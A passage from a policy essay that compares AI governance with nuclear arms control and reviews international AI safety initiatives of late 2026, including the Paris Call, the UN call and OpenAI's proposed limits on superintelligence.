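Acting early can go wrong too, because the first rules may lock in the leader's advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance, and they expect rivals to see similar AI proposals the same way. Early rules can also favor the leading companies within a country, since a safety test that costs millions would ruin a start-up but hardly affect a giant company. Belfield would avoid this by applying the strictest rules only above a certain amount of computing power, which only the richest companies can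 afford. That would spare start-ups, but it wouldn't help them challenge the leaders.

An early rule may or may not entrench the leader, depending on whom it restricts. A ban on building new AI data centres would protect companies that already had them. A cap on the capability of any model would let others catch up. A duty to keep customers' data from different services separate would make it harder for a leader in one market to take over the next. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for domestic rules that bind the leading companies, and weakest for a treaty that one power drafts while it is ahead.

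### What is different from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case as a guide to governing AI, but they also listed the ways it is a poor guide. The most important of these for concentrated control is that private companies lead AI development, whereas states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades.

In 1946 the American government could have handed over its own atomic plants, but a treaty on AI would bind companies only if each government then passed and enforced a law. However, Congress could bind an American company without its consent, because companies can't veto laws as Stalin could veto action at the UN. The Facebook and Network Solutions cases are better guides if the worry is that a company will gain too much power, and the nuclear cases are more useful if the worry is about a state.

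The danger was also easier to see in 1946. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb did. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the risk of accidents with AI was subtler and could sound fantastic. The gap has narrowed since then. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by the UN information centre UNRIC, reports that a scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI, acting alone or in the wrong hands, could do catastrophic damage. This much concern may help create an opportunity to govern AI, but the diplomats of 1946 failed even though the danger was obvious.

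The speed of AI makes early action more urgent and harder to get right. The Miami Herald quotes Guterres as saying that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. The IAEA's inspectors started work more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech, and the FTC's case against Meta took so long that the market changed before the judge ruled. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. Governments would do better to pass laws in general terms and let an agency update the details, as the FTC asked Congress to do for privacy in 2000.

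Zaidi and Dafoe also see no obvious limit to AI's value, whereas a country that can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs. This difference weakens the argument for waiting, because rivals may never reach the kind of balance that made the NPT possible.

It also makes cheating harder to deter. In the invented example of Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors would have to catch about 56% of failed attempts to arm if the new weapon were worth 60 to the cheater. At a value of 100, they would have to catch all of them, and above 100, no inspection would deter cheating unless the deal also became more valuable.

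Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has the bomb or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. The NPT could therefore draw its line at the first nuclear explosive, but a line for AI has to fall somewhere on a scale, and officials would need to keep moving it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting lead. In that case AI would look more like the bomb, and rules written after superintelligence arrived would be too late.

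Some of the differences make agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that today's great powers know much more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less directly opposed. Zaidi and Dafoe also treat the years from 1943 to 1951 as a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they put more weight on how people reasoned and negotiated than on the failure of the talks.

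### Could an agency inspect AI?

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would spread AI's benefits and check for misuse, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. It would monitor how countries regulate frontier AI. Under a separate agreement modelled on the NPT, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

The usual objection is that inspectors would have nothing physical to count. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones to China, and better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. A trained model is software, which people can copy without limit.

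Belfield replies that training a frontier model is hard to hide. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. He also describes a way to check whether declared chips are in use without seeing what they are doing. An auditor would send coded challenges to chips chosen at random, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run might fail to answer in time. If this proved reliable, it would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that made inspection dangerous in 1946.

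It would also share the main weakness of nuclear accounting, which is that nobody can audit what a country never declared. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find than uranium. Counting chips would do little about a model whose weights someone had already stolen or published. Belfield concedes that his case would be weaker if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power or across many scattered sites. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification for lessons about AI, thinks the problem may be manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

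Belfield's agency would attract governments mainly by offering access to scarce chips. Governments accepted the IAEA's inspections partly because they expected uranium to stay scarce, but it became cheap. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that control over chips is temporary, Belfield's agency could lose its appeal in the same way. Yet the IAEA kept its inspection powers after its bank failed, so an agreement that governments make during a shortage can survive the end of the shortage.

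Belfield also suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models in a joint project. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than leaving the work to a large company or a single state. The project would also put the most powerful AI under one institution, raising the same questions as the Atomic Development Authority about who appoints the board and who can remove it. His plan leaves agreements with adversaries until its fifth and last phase, so Beijing might well see it as an attempt to preserve an American advantage, as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

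### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Governments and companies put forward four AI initiatives in the autumn of 2026, and none created a binding limit on the leading companies or states.

| Initiative | Who had accepted it | What it would bind | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | A group of AI and technology executives | The companies' own conduct | "Morally", through self-regulation |
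| Paris Call, 9 November | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and alerts about serious incidents | Promises without penalties |
| UN call, 23 November | No agreed text yet | Potentially all member states, through shared testing, safeguards and oversight | Not at all until states agree |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | OpenAI | How far the leading companies' models may exceed human ability | Not at all until rivals agree |

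The White House accord (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026) resembles the American policy on online business in 1997. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the accord as focused mainly on self-regulation. Within the industry, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

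The Paris Call, published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more detailed. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having mechanisms that can shut models down, even during training. But they will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could sign without changing much. Signers also promise to comply strictly with national safety standards, but this has little force in countries without such standards. The declaration does not directly limit how much power one company may gain.

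The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version call for quick results on verification but do not explain how verification would work. The word "verification" is missing from the corresponding passage in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The declaration's first signers were six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported that day in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration therefore lacked the signatures of the two countries that any limit on state power would most need to bind.

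Guterres made his call at a summit in Barbados two weeks later. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop a framework within a year and back it with independent oversight, but allAfrica quotes him as asking them only to "begin discussions". The UN can offer wide participation, since 111 of the countries at its first global dialogue on AI governance in July had never joined a discussion of AI before. That could make a framework fairer than one written by the leading powers, as developing countries made the IAEA's Board somewhat fairer, but it would not make those powers accept it.

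OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, comes closest to a rule that would bind the powerful. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

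A movable limit suits a technology whose value rises gradually, but the companies would first have to agree on how to measure a model's ability against a person's. Even with a perfect measure, a company whose models stayed within the limit could still win most of the market, and OpenAI relies on competition to help prevent a concentration of power.

Two leaders at the Barbados summit suggested ways to bind companies without waiting for the United States or China. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to make sales conditional on a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off a model in an emergency. The European Union already uses access to its market this way to enforce the Digital Markets Act, but Barbados has far less bargaining power. Mottley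 also warned that action was coming too late. Guterres, who set the one-year deadline, leaves office at the end of December 2026, about eleven months before it expires.
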